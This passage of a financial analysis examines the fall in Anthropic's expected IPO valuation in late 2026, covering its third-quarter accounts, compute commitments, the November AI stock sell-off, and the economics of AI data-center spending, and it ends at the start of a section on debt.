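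The October 14 briefing added the preliminary third-quarter revenue and the news of an adjusted profit. The public prospectus of October 26 added the accounts for the first half of 2026. The public first saw the full third-quarter results on November 2, when Anthropic filed its first amendment. They included final revenue of $16.96 billion (up 47%, after 144% in the second quarter), an operating loss, a $23.3 billion net loss and about $895 billion of commitments. Coverage of the price range on November 10 included the run rates for September and October.

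The operating loss can't explain the fall to $1.5 trillion, because the investors who lowered the figure had just heard that Anthropic was profitable by its own preferred measure. The loss may have helped keep the figure from recovering.

### The third-quarter accounts

The third-quarter figures in the next table come from Shao's *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (2026) and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The half-year totals come from Inquisitr and from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Entries marked "about" are calculated from those figures.

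| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about 72% | about $14.4 billion |
| Second | $11.56 billion | about $5.6 billion | about 48% | $66.3 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $9.9 billion | about 58% | $23.3 billion |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing. Zinner explains that this ratio then fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity the company had ordered in advance. In the third quarter of 2026 the ratio rose, because computing costs grew 77% while revenue grew 47%.

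About $5 billion of the $9.9 billion went to short-term computing capacity. Anthropic normally orders computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. When its customers or researchers need more than it has ordered, it has to buy the rest at short notice and at a higher price. The overspending is less alarming than it first appears, because a company with too few customers would not have this problem. But it does mean Anthropic's extra revenue was costing more to earn.

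Most reports blamed this short-term computing for the operating loss of $567 million, which followed a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Radar Digital adds a second cause that Anthropic gave, accounting expenses with no immediate effect on cash, and the margins suggest that these expenses mattered a great deal. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which excludes stock-based pay and some other large costs, fell from 19% of revenue to 15% but rose in dollars from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion. The excluded costs must therefore have grown from roughly $1.2 billion to $3.1 billion, an increase larger than the whole swing from profit to loss. Still, a 12% discount on the short-term computing would have avoided the loss.

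Coverage of the October briefing gives an adjusted margin of 11% for the year so far. That average includes a weak first quarter, so it could keep rising even as the latest quarter's margin fell. Anyone who relied on it would have learned only in November that the quarterly margin had dropped from 19% to 15%.

The professionals Shao interviewed after the filing disagreed about how much this mattered. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, said the pressure on margins had come sooner than he expected. Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI thought it could be rational to pay extra for computing, since the first company to reach a new level of capability often wins the revenue that follows. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put Anthropic's gross margin, which subtracts only the cost of serving customers, at a healthy 85%, though he too expected computing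 costs to reduce profits. The company was not short of money, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and $6.6 billion of cash from operations over nine months.

### How a rising value produces a paper loss

The operating loss was $567 million, about a fortieth of that quarter's net loss. Most of the remaining $22.7 billion came from convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

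Suppose a startup borrows $100 from an investor and promises to repay the loan with 10 shares, each worth $10. A year later the business is thriving and each share is worth $25, so the startup owes $250 worth of shares. If it has to record the loan at its current value, it must report the $150 increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no money. When the loan converts into the 10 shares, the debt disappears.

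The paper loss on the notes grows as Anthropic's value rises. The company's largest quarterly loss of the year, $66.3 billion, came in the quarter when investors valued it at $965 billion. In 2025 the same effect accounted for about $34 billion of a $42 billion net loss. If Anthropic's value had dropped during a quarter, the notes would have produced a paper profit.

The other shareholders do bear a cost. In the example, the startup has handed over shares worth $250 for $100 in cash, so everybody else owns a smaller part of the company than if it had waited and sold shares at $25. But the fully diluted valuation already reflects this, because it counts the lender's shares. An investor who also lowered the price because of the $23.3 billion would count that cost twice.

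### What the $518 billion and the $895 billion cover

The total given for Anthropic's computing commitments rose from $518 billion in late September to $895.4 billion on November 2, but most of the increase appears to come from a change in what the total covers.

The September figure came from the confidential draft. Anthropic expected to spend at least that much over a decade with six partners, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. Dina lists the largest parts as $111.1 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $31.4 billion with Microsoft and about $161.2 billion in equipment leases tied to the chip company Broadcom. For about 80% of the total, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay however little computing it used. Those four parts add up to almost exactly 80%. The agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth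 up to $84.5 billion, were easier to leave.

The November figure adds up purchase commitments and leases through 2045, including leases on sites that have not opened yet. EconoTimes warns in *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) that the two totals cover different periods. Commitments to the three big cloud providers are the easiest to compare, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the November minimums.

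| | September draft | November 2 filing |
|---|---|---|
| Total | at least $518 billion | $895.4 billion |
| Period | about a decade | to 2045 |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion |

Together the three rose by $23.7 billion, only about 6% of the difference between the totals. Some of the rest may be new contracts with other suppliers, but a large part probably existed already. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the October 26 prospectus included at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion in total with chip leases.

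About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is under agreements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build. The total also excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed value. By November 10 the total had risen slightly to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

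The timing of the payments matters more than their total. Anthropic was due to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, about half of the cash it held. It expected the commitments to cost $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $116 billion a year from October 2027. October's revenue run rate of $81 billion would not cover that. But if revenue reaches the $190 billion to $200 billion forecast for 2028, $116 billion would be around 60% of it, close to the share spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has in effect ordered computing power based on the growth it expects. After 2030, the average payment falls to about $30 billion a year.

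### Growth, or the cost of growth?

Ipek Ozkardeskaya, a senior analyst at Swissquote Bank, said the fall from $2 trillion "reflects a change in focus from revenue growth alone" to the commitments and spending needed to sustain that growth. She made the remarks, quoted by Inquisitr, on the day Anthropic published its price range.

The dates count against her explanation for October. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) says The Information had put Anthropic's computing deals at $517 billion on September 6. Three weeks later, Wang reported the $518 billion figure and still wrote that the sale could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. The big drop came after a meeting with fairly good news about costs. Vinn and Sen report that the results eased some worries about the expense of AI and that slower growth caused the disappointment.

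Some evidence supports her. The Wallstreetcn headline with the $1.5 trillion figure appeared only two days after Reuters explained how hard the commitments were to cancel, and investors selling CoreWeave in October were worried about an AI boom built on borrowed money. But her description fits November better, when the operating loss and the $895 billion were public. Trzcinka told Shao that the key question was whether revenue could grow fast enough to absorb the commitments.

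His question also shows why growth and cost are hard to separate. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether or not it has customers for it, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. In a prospectus passage quoted by Kahn, the company wrote that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. The same commitment looks more dangerous at 47% growth a quarter than at 144%. Investors could therefore have become more worried about costs even if they were still thinking mainly about growth.

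For some weeks after the briefing, $1.5 trillion was the lowest valuation under discussion. On November 3, Shao still described Anthropic as seeking $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, with institutional investors reportedly pushing for the bottom of that range. Three days later, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic had been targeting $1.5 trillion and might not get it. By then AI stocks had plunged, and investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

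## What happened in the November sell-off, and what did it do to the price?

AI stocks had been falling for a month before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, which tracks nearly all shares listed on the Nasdaq exchange, closed at a record on October 6. The index then had its worst week in months during the week of Anthropic's investor briefing, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). KSL's *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* reported that by October 22, Anthropic's was the only technology IPO left on the autumn calendar.

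The index was about 8% below its record on election day, calculated from that week's closing figures, and nearly 12% below it two days later. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came before vote counting began.

### From election day to November 23

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. They also won the governorship of Texas, where many large data centers are planned, with a candidate who had campaigned for a temporary halt to building them. Several states voted on a total of 41 ballot measures to slow data center construction, and most passed, according to *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

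The stock market rallied at first. On November 4 the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 3%, its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. Oil had fallen by more than 8%, and investors seemed to hope that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president would keep each other's policies steady. But shares in companies that sell to data centers were already falling. The power producer Vistra lost 14%, the equipment maker Vertiv 13% and the chip designer Nvidia about 3%. Amazon, Meta and Google, which pay for the data centers, rose.

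Asian markets fell overnight, and on November 5 selling became widespread in the United States. The Nasdaq 100 had its worst day since March 2020. The next table combines closing figures from The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) and KSL's *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*.

| Company or index | Business | Change on November 5 |
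|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | −17% |
| Nebius | Renting out AI computing power | −15% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chips | −12.3% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI computing power | −10% |
| Nvidia | Chips | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −7.4% |
| Nasdaq 100 | | −6.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | | −5.5% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −3.6% |
| Amazon, Alphabet | Cloud computing and other businesses | −2.2% each |

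Three data center operators, Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, each lost more than 14%. The next day, stocks in Tokyo and Seoul fell 6%, but American AI stocks recovered a little. Nvidia gained 2.8%, and IREN rose 20% after reporting better results than analysts expected.

Nvidia's shares closed down more than 4% on Monday, November 9. Nolan reported that the company's board had opened an independent investigation after press reports about its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Anthropic filed its price range the next morning.

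Huang resigned on November 12. The next day, Nvidia fell another 2% and AMD fell 8.75%, and the bank HSBC cut its price target for Nvidia from $360 to $170, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, still gained 2.5% over the week, which Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026) describes as its biggest weekly gain since August. The index finished the week at 7,561.67, almost exactly where it had stood on election day.

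The recovery didn't last. By November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the market was at seven-month lows. The S&P 500 fell 2%, its sixth loss in a row, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% to 23,879, almost 2% below its November 5 close. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributes the losses to worries that the AI boom might be over.

Nvidia's board approved Huang's return on November 23. That afternoon, CoreWeave was up 21% and the software and cloud company Oracle was up 12%, according to *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026). The S&P 500 was up about 4% on the day but only about 1% above its November 19 close, so it must have fallen further on the 20th. By November 27, the market was heading for a strong weekly gain (*Stocks rise and keep Wall Street on track*, Associated Press, 2026).

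### $2.3 trillion, $2.5 trillion or $3 trillion?

Reports of November 5 disagree on how much value was lost and which index lost it. *Tech Stocks Just Had Their Worst Day Since 2020* (Ehsan, 2026) and Bloomberg put the Nasdaq 100's loss at $2.3 trillion. KSL and Hürriyet Daily News report a $2.5 trillion loss for the Nasdaq Composite, while a Reuters story in The Straits Times gives the same figure for the Nasdaq 100.

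The $2.3 trillion loss is probably for the Nasdaq 100 and the $2.5 trillion loss for the Composite, which contains the same companies and thousands of others. The percentages support this. If $2.3 trillion was a 6.4% fall, the Nasdaq 100 companies had been worth about $36 trillion. If $2.5 trillion was a 5.5% fall, the Composite companies had been worth about $45 trillion. The smaller companies only in the Composite would then have lost $0.2 trillion out of $9 trillion, or about 2%, which is plausible on a day when chip and AI stocks fell hardest.

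Gioino's figure of roughly $3 trillion covers all American stocks, and she published it before the market closed. The Nasdaq 100's loss was a record in dollars but not as a percentage, because the companies in the index had grown so large.

The Composite fell 5.5% on November 5 alone, though that figure is sometimes given as the fall for the whole week, including by Nolan. Gains on the surrounding days offset part of the losses, so over the week the index lost 3.4% and the S&P 500 lost 2.7%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*.

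### Why did AI stocks fall?

Most analysts blamed the election for the sell-off. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading said the lasting theme would be slower data center construction, especially since Democrats had won so many governorships. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the data center capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028 at risk.

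The trading of November 4 is good evidence for this explanation. If investors expect fewer data centers, shares in the companies that equip them should fall, while shares in the companies that pay for them might rise because those companies would spend less. Both happened that day. A general fear of regulation would have hurt Amazon and Google on the first day as well. The new Congress was also limited in what it could do, because the president could still veto its bills, as AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026) points out.

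The election is a less convincing explanation for the timing. Investors knew the main results on Wednesday morning, when the indexes rose, and Ehsan notes that nobody announced bad news on Thursday. The chip company Qualcomm had missed analysts' estimates on Wednesday evening, though, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data center projects run by Nebius, IREN and a third company. Neither seems important enough to explain a $2 trillion loss. Investors may have needed a day to think the election results through, or they may have seen prices falling in Asia and sold because others were selling, but it's impossible to tell which from the price data.

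Others pointed to debt. Many of the smaller companies that build or rent out AI computing power depend on loans, and lenders had become nervous about them. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower fails to repay, and on November 5 the price of using them to insure $100 of CoreWeave's debt for a year reached a record of about $12.68. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their market value since October 6. Most of that loss came before November 5, so the election can't have been their main problem.

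Investors sold on November 5 because they worried about whether particular AI companies could repay their loans, not because interest rates had risen. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences other borrowing rates, had been above 5.30% in October and fell to 4.84% that day, its lowest in two months. Worries about repayment can get worse even while general rates are falling.

High share prices are the third common explanation. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management said the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research welcomed the fall, because he thought it better for a bubble to deflate slowly than to burst. Expensive stocks have further to fall when something goes wrong, so high prices may help explain the size of the drop. They don't explain its timing, since the same stocks had been just as expensive in September.

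The three explanations fit together fairly well if the election triggered the fall and high prices and debt made it so large. Keith Lerner of Truist Advisory Services thought the week's swings were more a knee-jerk reaction than a guide to how stocks would do under a Democratic Congress. The S&P 500's return to its election-day level by November 13 supports his view, because the ballot measures were still in place and the next Congress was no friendlier to data centers than a week earlier.

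Nvidia's troubles added a separate shock. The company sells chips to much of the industry and helps finance its customers. Thomas Hayes, chairman of Great Hill Capital, thought that Huang's departure would end this financing and called it "a short-term death blow to the industry". The surge on his return suggests that many investors agreed about his importance. Anthropic also had a direct interest, because Nvidia had agreed to buy an estimated $10 billion of its stock, according to *Anthropic forges ahead with its IPO even as AI fears mount* (Condon, 2026). Of these events, only the November 9 fall came early enough to affect the price range.

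### What prospective buyers asked for

A falling market can lower the price of an IPO even if nothing has changed at the company. When comparable listed companies get cheaper, the company going public should too. Funds that have just lost money on AI stocks may not want to buy more of them, or may have to sell other holdings at a bad price to pay for the new shares. When prices swing widely, the shares are more likely to drop soon after the sale, so buyers will want a bigger discount. On November 5 the VIX, an index of the price swings that investors expect, rose by about 70%.

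That day, The Wall Street Journal reported that three major investors who planned to take part in the IPO thought Anthropic would have to accept a valuation below $1.5 trillion, and one suggested closer to $1 trillion. The Jerusalem Post's account of the report, *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*, adds that one prospective investor proposed raising about $80 billion instead of $100 billion and another mentioned a possible delay. On the morning of November 6, Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026) cited four people familiar with the discussions as saying that potential investors doubted the roadshow could begin the following week.

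Later on November 6, Bloomberg reported, citing a single source, that some prospective investors were now discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. 华尔街见闻's *AI抛售潮冲击Anthropic IPO，潜在估值预期下调至1.2万亿—1.3万亿美元* (2026) relays the views of several professionals named in Bloomberg's article. Stephan Kemper of BNP Paribas expected a price at the bottom of the rumored range of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, or 10% to 15% below it (about $1.28 trillion to $1.35 trillion). David Rainville, who manages a technology portfolio at Sycomore Asset Management, thought Anthropic would have no trouble finding investors at $1.2 trillion. Max Kettner of HSBC thought a valuation below $1 trillion would be safer for investors. He worried most about a repeat of SpaceX's listing, after which the shares rose briefly and then plunged.

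*Anthropic's IPO Is Cratering* (Tangermann, 2026) gives the lowest figure attributed to Bloomberg's reporting, $1.1 trillion, and describes it as a bid that some investors were considering.

Most of these people were possible buyers or worked for firms that might be, and a buyer gains by talking the price down. November 6 was an especially good day to do that because the range was due within days, and a seller who had just watched the market lose $2.5 trillion might have believed almost any low number. So the $1 trillion figure is best read as an opening bid. It would have valued Anthropic at barely more than investors had in May, when its revenue was much lower.

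The Journal's report also included a reason for a smaller price cut. A person familiar with the figures said that Anthropic's run rate had passed $80 billion by the end of October, and some potential investors wanted to see that month's results before assuming a large cut was inevitable. Anthropic didn't publish the October figure until November 10, when it also announced the price range. The figure was evidence against the October complaints that growth was slowing.

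OpenAI was having similar difficulties. It had secured about $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted to raise, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 11% below the $1.4 trillion it had aimed for, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Faces Investor Pushback Amid AI Stock Selloff*. Investors were evidently paying less for AI developers in general, so Anthropic's own accounts can explain only part of the change in its price.

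Anthropic could still have postponed the IPO, but Michael Field, chief equity strategist at the research firm Morningstar, told Bloomberg that a delay might hurt the valuation more in the longer term than accepting a slightly lower price immediately. It would also have looked like bad news about the whole industry. The other way to deal with nervous buyers was to start with a low price and raise it if orders came in, as the chip company Cerebras and the design software company Figma had done. By November, both companies' shares were trading below their offer prices, so buyers had reason to be wary of this method too.

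### How much of the gap came after November 3?

At the midpoint of the filed range, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation was about $1.33 trillion, $670 billion below $2 trillion. The valuation under discussion had already fallen to about $1.5 trillion before the election, which accounts for $500 billion of the difference. The remaining $170 billion, about a quarter of the total, came after November 3.

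The split depends on which point in the price range one uses, and on whether the October figure was $1.5 trillion or the midpoint of the $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion that Bloomberg reported.

| Point in the range | Total shortfall from $2 trillion | Part after November 3, starting from $1.5 trillion | Part after November 3, starting from $1.45 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, $1.41 trillion | $590 billion | $90 billion (15%) | $40 billion (7%) |
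| Midpoint, $1.33 trillion | $670 billion | $170 billion (25%) | $120 billion (18%) |
| Bottom, $1.26 trillion | $740 billion | $240 billion (32%) | $190 billion (26%) |

On any of these assumptions, at least two-thirds of the shortfall came before the election. The market was in trouble by November 10, as headlines reporting the range alongside the sell-off said, but most of the fall from $2 trillion had happened about three weeks earlier.

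The November cut is also about as large as one would expect from the market alone. The price fell 8%, from $1.45 trillion to $1.33 trillion. On November 5 the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% and the chip index fell 12.3%, so Anthropic's price fell about as much as the shares investors were comparing it to. Some press figures had implied a larger cut. The middle of Bloomberg's November 6 range was $1.25 trillion, $80 billion below the midpoint of the terms Anthropic filed.

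These calculations assume that all the figures count shares the same way, but it is unclear from the news reports whether they do. With 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the IPO, a market capitalization of $1.5 trillion implies the same price per share as a fully diluted valuation of about $2.1 trillion. If the August backers meant fully diluted valuation and the October investors meant market capitalization, the price did not fall in October, and the whole drop came in November.

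This is unlikely. Bloomberg's report presented $2 trillion, $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion and $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion as successive stages of one discussion, and the people at the October briefing clearly thought they were lowering their estimates. The November figures also make more sense fully diluted. On about 18 billion shares, $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion comes to $67 to $72 a share, just under Anthropic's filed range. On the outstanding shares alone, it comes to $92 to $99, which would mean Anthropic asked for about a fifth less than investors were already discussing. Still, a counting difference of a few percent could easily have gone unnoticed. On a $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% is $75 billion, nearly half of the November part at the midpoint.

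The sell-off may not have caused everything that happened after November 3. When the market fell, investors were still absorbing the losses and commitments in Anthropic's November 2 filing. Michael Alfaro, chief investment officer of Gallo Partners, told Bloomberg before the plunge that Anthropic should aim for $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion if it wanted a high-quality order book. The midpoint of the range lies within his figures, so at least one investor had arrived at roughly the final terms before the sell-off. October's strong revenue, on the other hand, should have raised the price. The $170 billion is the net result of all these influences.

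## Why do investors doubt that AI spending will pay?

Investors had doubts about AI spending long before they sold in November. Four companies' capital spending in 2026 will be more than five times the current annualized revenue of the two largest AI developers. Chips lose their value within a few years, so AI revenue has to multiply quickly for the chips' owners to recover their money.

Anthropic rents most of its computing, so doubts about AI spending affect it indirectly. A glut of data centers would lower rents, which should help a tenant. But Anthropic has already committed to about $900 billion of computing, and a competitor that signed its contracts later could pay less. Anthropic's suppliers are also among its investors, and they would have less to invest if their data centers were empty.

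### What the largest companies are spending

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collected the companies' plans from their October earnings reports and calls. The last column shows free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital spending.

| Company | Capital spending planned for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
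| Amazon | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | up to $205 billion | Negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | Negative |
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | Negative |

The first four add up to about $740 billion. In May, Goldman Sachs expected the biggest technology companies to spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, double the 2025 figure, according to Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). Several banks expect spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

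Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's was about $50 billion, for a total of about $131 billion. Comparing that total with AI spending overstates the gap, because some of the spending supports older businesses such as advertising and ordinary cloud computing, and the total excludes what Google, Microsoft and others earn from their own AI products. But spending would still far exceed revenue after any plausible correction.

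A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Alphabet and Meta are two of the most profitable companies in history. They can report high profits while they are short of cash because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. If a company pays $100 for chips that it expects to use for five years, its free cash flow falls by $100 in the first year but its profit falls by $20. *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI* (Lair, 2026) therefore argues that no company's income statement yet shows the full effect of the spending. If the chips wear out or become obsolete after three years, the profits reported until then will have been too high.

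Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Stanciuc. Alphabet accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the commitments are for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion are for other orders.

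Part of this total is for content licenses at Alphabet and Amazon and consumer hardware at Meta rather than AI, and the companies don't all report their commitments the same way. However, IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) notes that the total leaves out existing leases and debts.

Longer-term projections are less alarming than they sound. The accounting firm PwC thinks the world could spend more than $30 trillion on data centers by 2050, according to Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026). Spread over 24 years, that is about $1.25 trillion a year, not far above what banks expect for 2027.

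### OpenAI's growth and losses

OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. It was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter and almost three times as high as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The company's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%.

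Despite that improvement, OpenAI would never reach a profit if its costs kept rising by more than its revenue. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and the loss by $0.8 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of sales. The loss shrank as a share of revenue because losing 24 cents on an extra dollar is better than losing $1.50.

Some reports, including Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), give the quarter's operating loss as $13.5 billion. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), and adding that back gives exactly $13.5 billion.

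OpenAI's growth then appears to have stopped. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its plan (as cited in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

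Quarterly revenue can keep rising after the run rate has stopped growing. If OpenAI's run rate stays at its September level of $50 billion a year, the company will take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Investors who wait for the quarterly figure may learn of a slowdown months late.

News of the stall came out in December, too late to have lowered Anthropic's price range. When Anthropic published the range on November 10, OpenAI was telling its own investors about growth of nearly 50%. But investors had received one warning on October 8, when AI stocks fell on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

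The stall is also weaker evidence about the industry than about OpenAI. Forlini mentions data showing that Google's newest model was winning customers, and if OpenAI's customers are only moving to competitors, total demand may still be rising. OpenAI could survive a long pause. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

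### Are customers getting their money's worth?

Businesses can't keep paying for AI indefinitely unless it helps them earn or save more than it costs. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* likewise says that spending on data centers at this scale makes sense only if the companies that rent the capacity become more productive.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 professionals and business leaders for its August 2026 report. Nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI for at least one function, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. But only 37% saw a meaningful effect on their organization's operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, according to a September article in Fortune (2026).

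Savings on staff have also been smaller than companies expected. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of respondents reporting workforce cuts was about half the share who had predicted them a year earlier. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that running costs limit the use of AI at several companies, although most organizations plan to invest more.

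The unchanged 37% suggests that profits don't quickly follow adoption, but it's weaker evidence that AI creates no value. The share could stay the same while the gains at those companies grew, and a company whose competitors also use AI may have to pass its savings on to customers as lower prices. The 80% figure deserves at least as much caution, because people are poor judges of their own productivity.

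### What $100 billion of data centers has to earn

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers and their chips, and rents out the computing power. Assume everything lasts five years and is then worthless, electricity, staff and repairs cost $10 billion a year, and investors require a 10% annual return. These are round numbers for illustration.

Recovering the $100 billion takes $20 billion a year. Investors also want a return on the money they have not yet recovered, which adds about $6.4 billion a year. The total of $26.4 billion comes from the formula for equal yearly payments, cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where r is the required return and n is the number of years. Running costs add about $10 billion, so the data centers have to bring in about $36.4 billion a year.

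The next table shows how the yearly revenue needed changes with the assumptions, with running costs always at $10 billion.

| Useful life | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $47 billion | $50 billion | $54 billion |
| 5 years | $33 billion | $36 billion | $40 billion |
| 8 years | $25 billion | $29 billion | $32 billion |

The chips' useful life matters most. Cutting it from five years to three adds about $14 billion a year, while raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only about $3 billion. Two investors who agree on everything else can disagree about whether a data center will pay because one expects customers to rent four-year-old chips and the other doesn't.

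On the middle assumptions, the $740 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 has to bring in about $269 billion a year for five years. If AI developers rented all the capacity that money buys and spent 58% of their revenue on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, they would need revenue of about $464 billion a year. That is three and a half times what Anthropic and OpenAI now take in.

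Each further year of spending raises the requirement. After five years at the same level, the data centers would need about $1.35 trillion a year and the developers about $2.3 trillion. The consulting firm Bain estimated that the build-out would require $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by 2030, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. The two calculations use different assumptions but produce figures of similar scale.

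The example probably overstates how much AI revenue the companies need, for two reasons. Buildings and power connections last far longer than chips, so part of the investment will still be useful after five years. The companies will also use much of the capacity themselves. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that its investment would "support both our core business and emerging AI initiatives". If better chips help Meta sell more advertising, that return will never appear as AI revenue.

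### When suppliers invest in their customers

Some of the money that AI developers spend on computing comes from their suppliers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 in a startup, which spends the $10 on chips. The chip maker reports $10 of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. If other investors take those sales as proof of demand, they may pay for more factories and data centers.

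The technology blog of IEEE ComSoc, an engineering association's communications society, describes AI spending as a closed loop and concludes that such a loop "is not a business model". Nvidia sells chips to the cloud companies, which rent computing to the developers they have invested in.

Anthropic's $26 billion private placement with seven of its suppliers looks like a clear case. The sum equals about 37% of the $69.8 billion Anthropic was due to pay under its computing commitments in the 12 months after September.

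A defender of the deal can reply that the seven were buying a stake in a scarce kind of customer. A data center without tenants earns nothing, and very few companies can fill a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than $1 trillion of the roughly $2 trillion in orders that the major cloud companies have yet to fulfill, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. A supplier that owns part of Anthropic gets a share of the profits its chips make possible, and it may be more likely to keep Anthropic as a customer. The seven also paid the same price as the public, so the shares included no hidden discount or subsidy.

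The price is the weaker part of this reply, because the seven had agreed to spend a fixed sum at any price. Anthropic's accounts are a better defense, because its sales alone more than covered its computing bill in the third quarter. OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion before stock-based pay, more than twice its revenue, and money from investors had to cover the difference. The charge of circular financing therefore fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

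But even a fairly priced investment concentrates risk. If Anthropic gets into trouble, a supplier that owns its shares loses money on them at the same time as it loses a major customer. Because half of the order backlog depends on two developers, this could happen to several cloud companies at once.

### What debt changes

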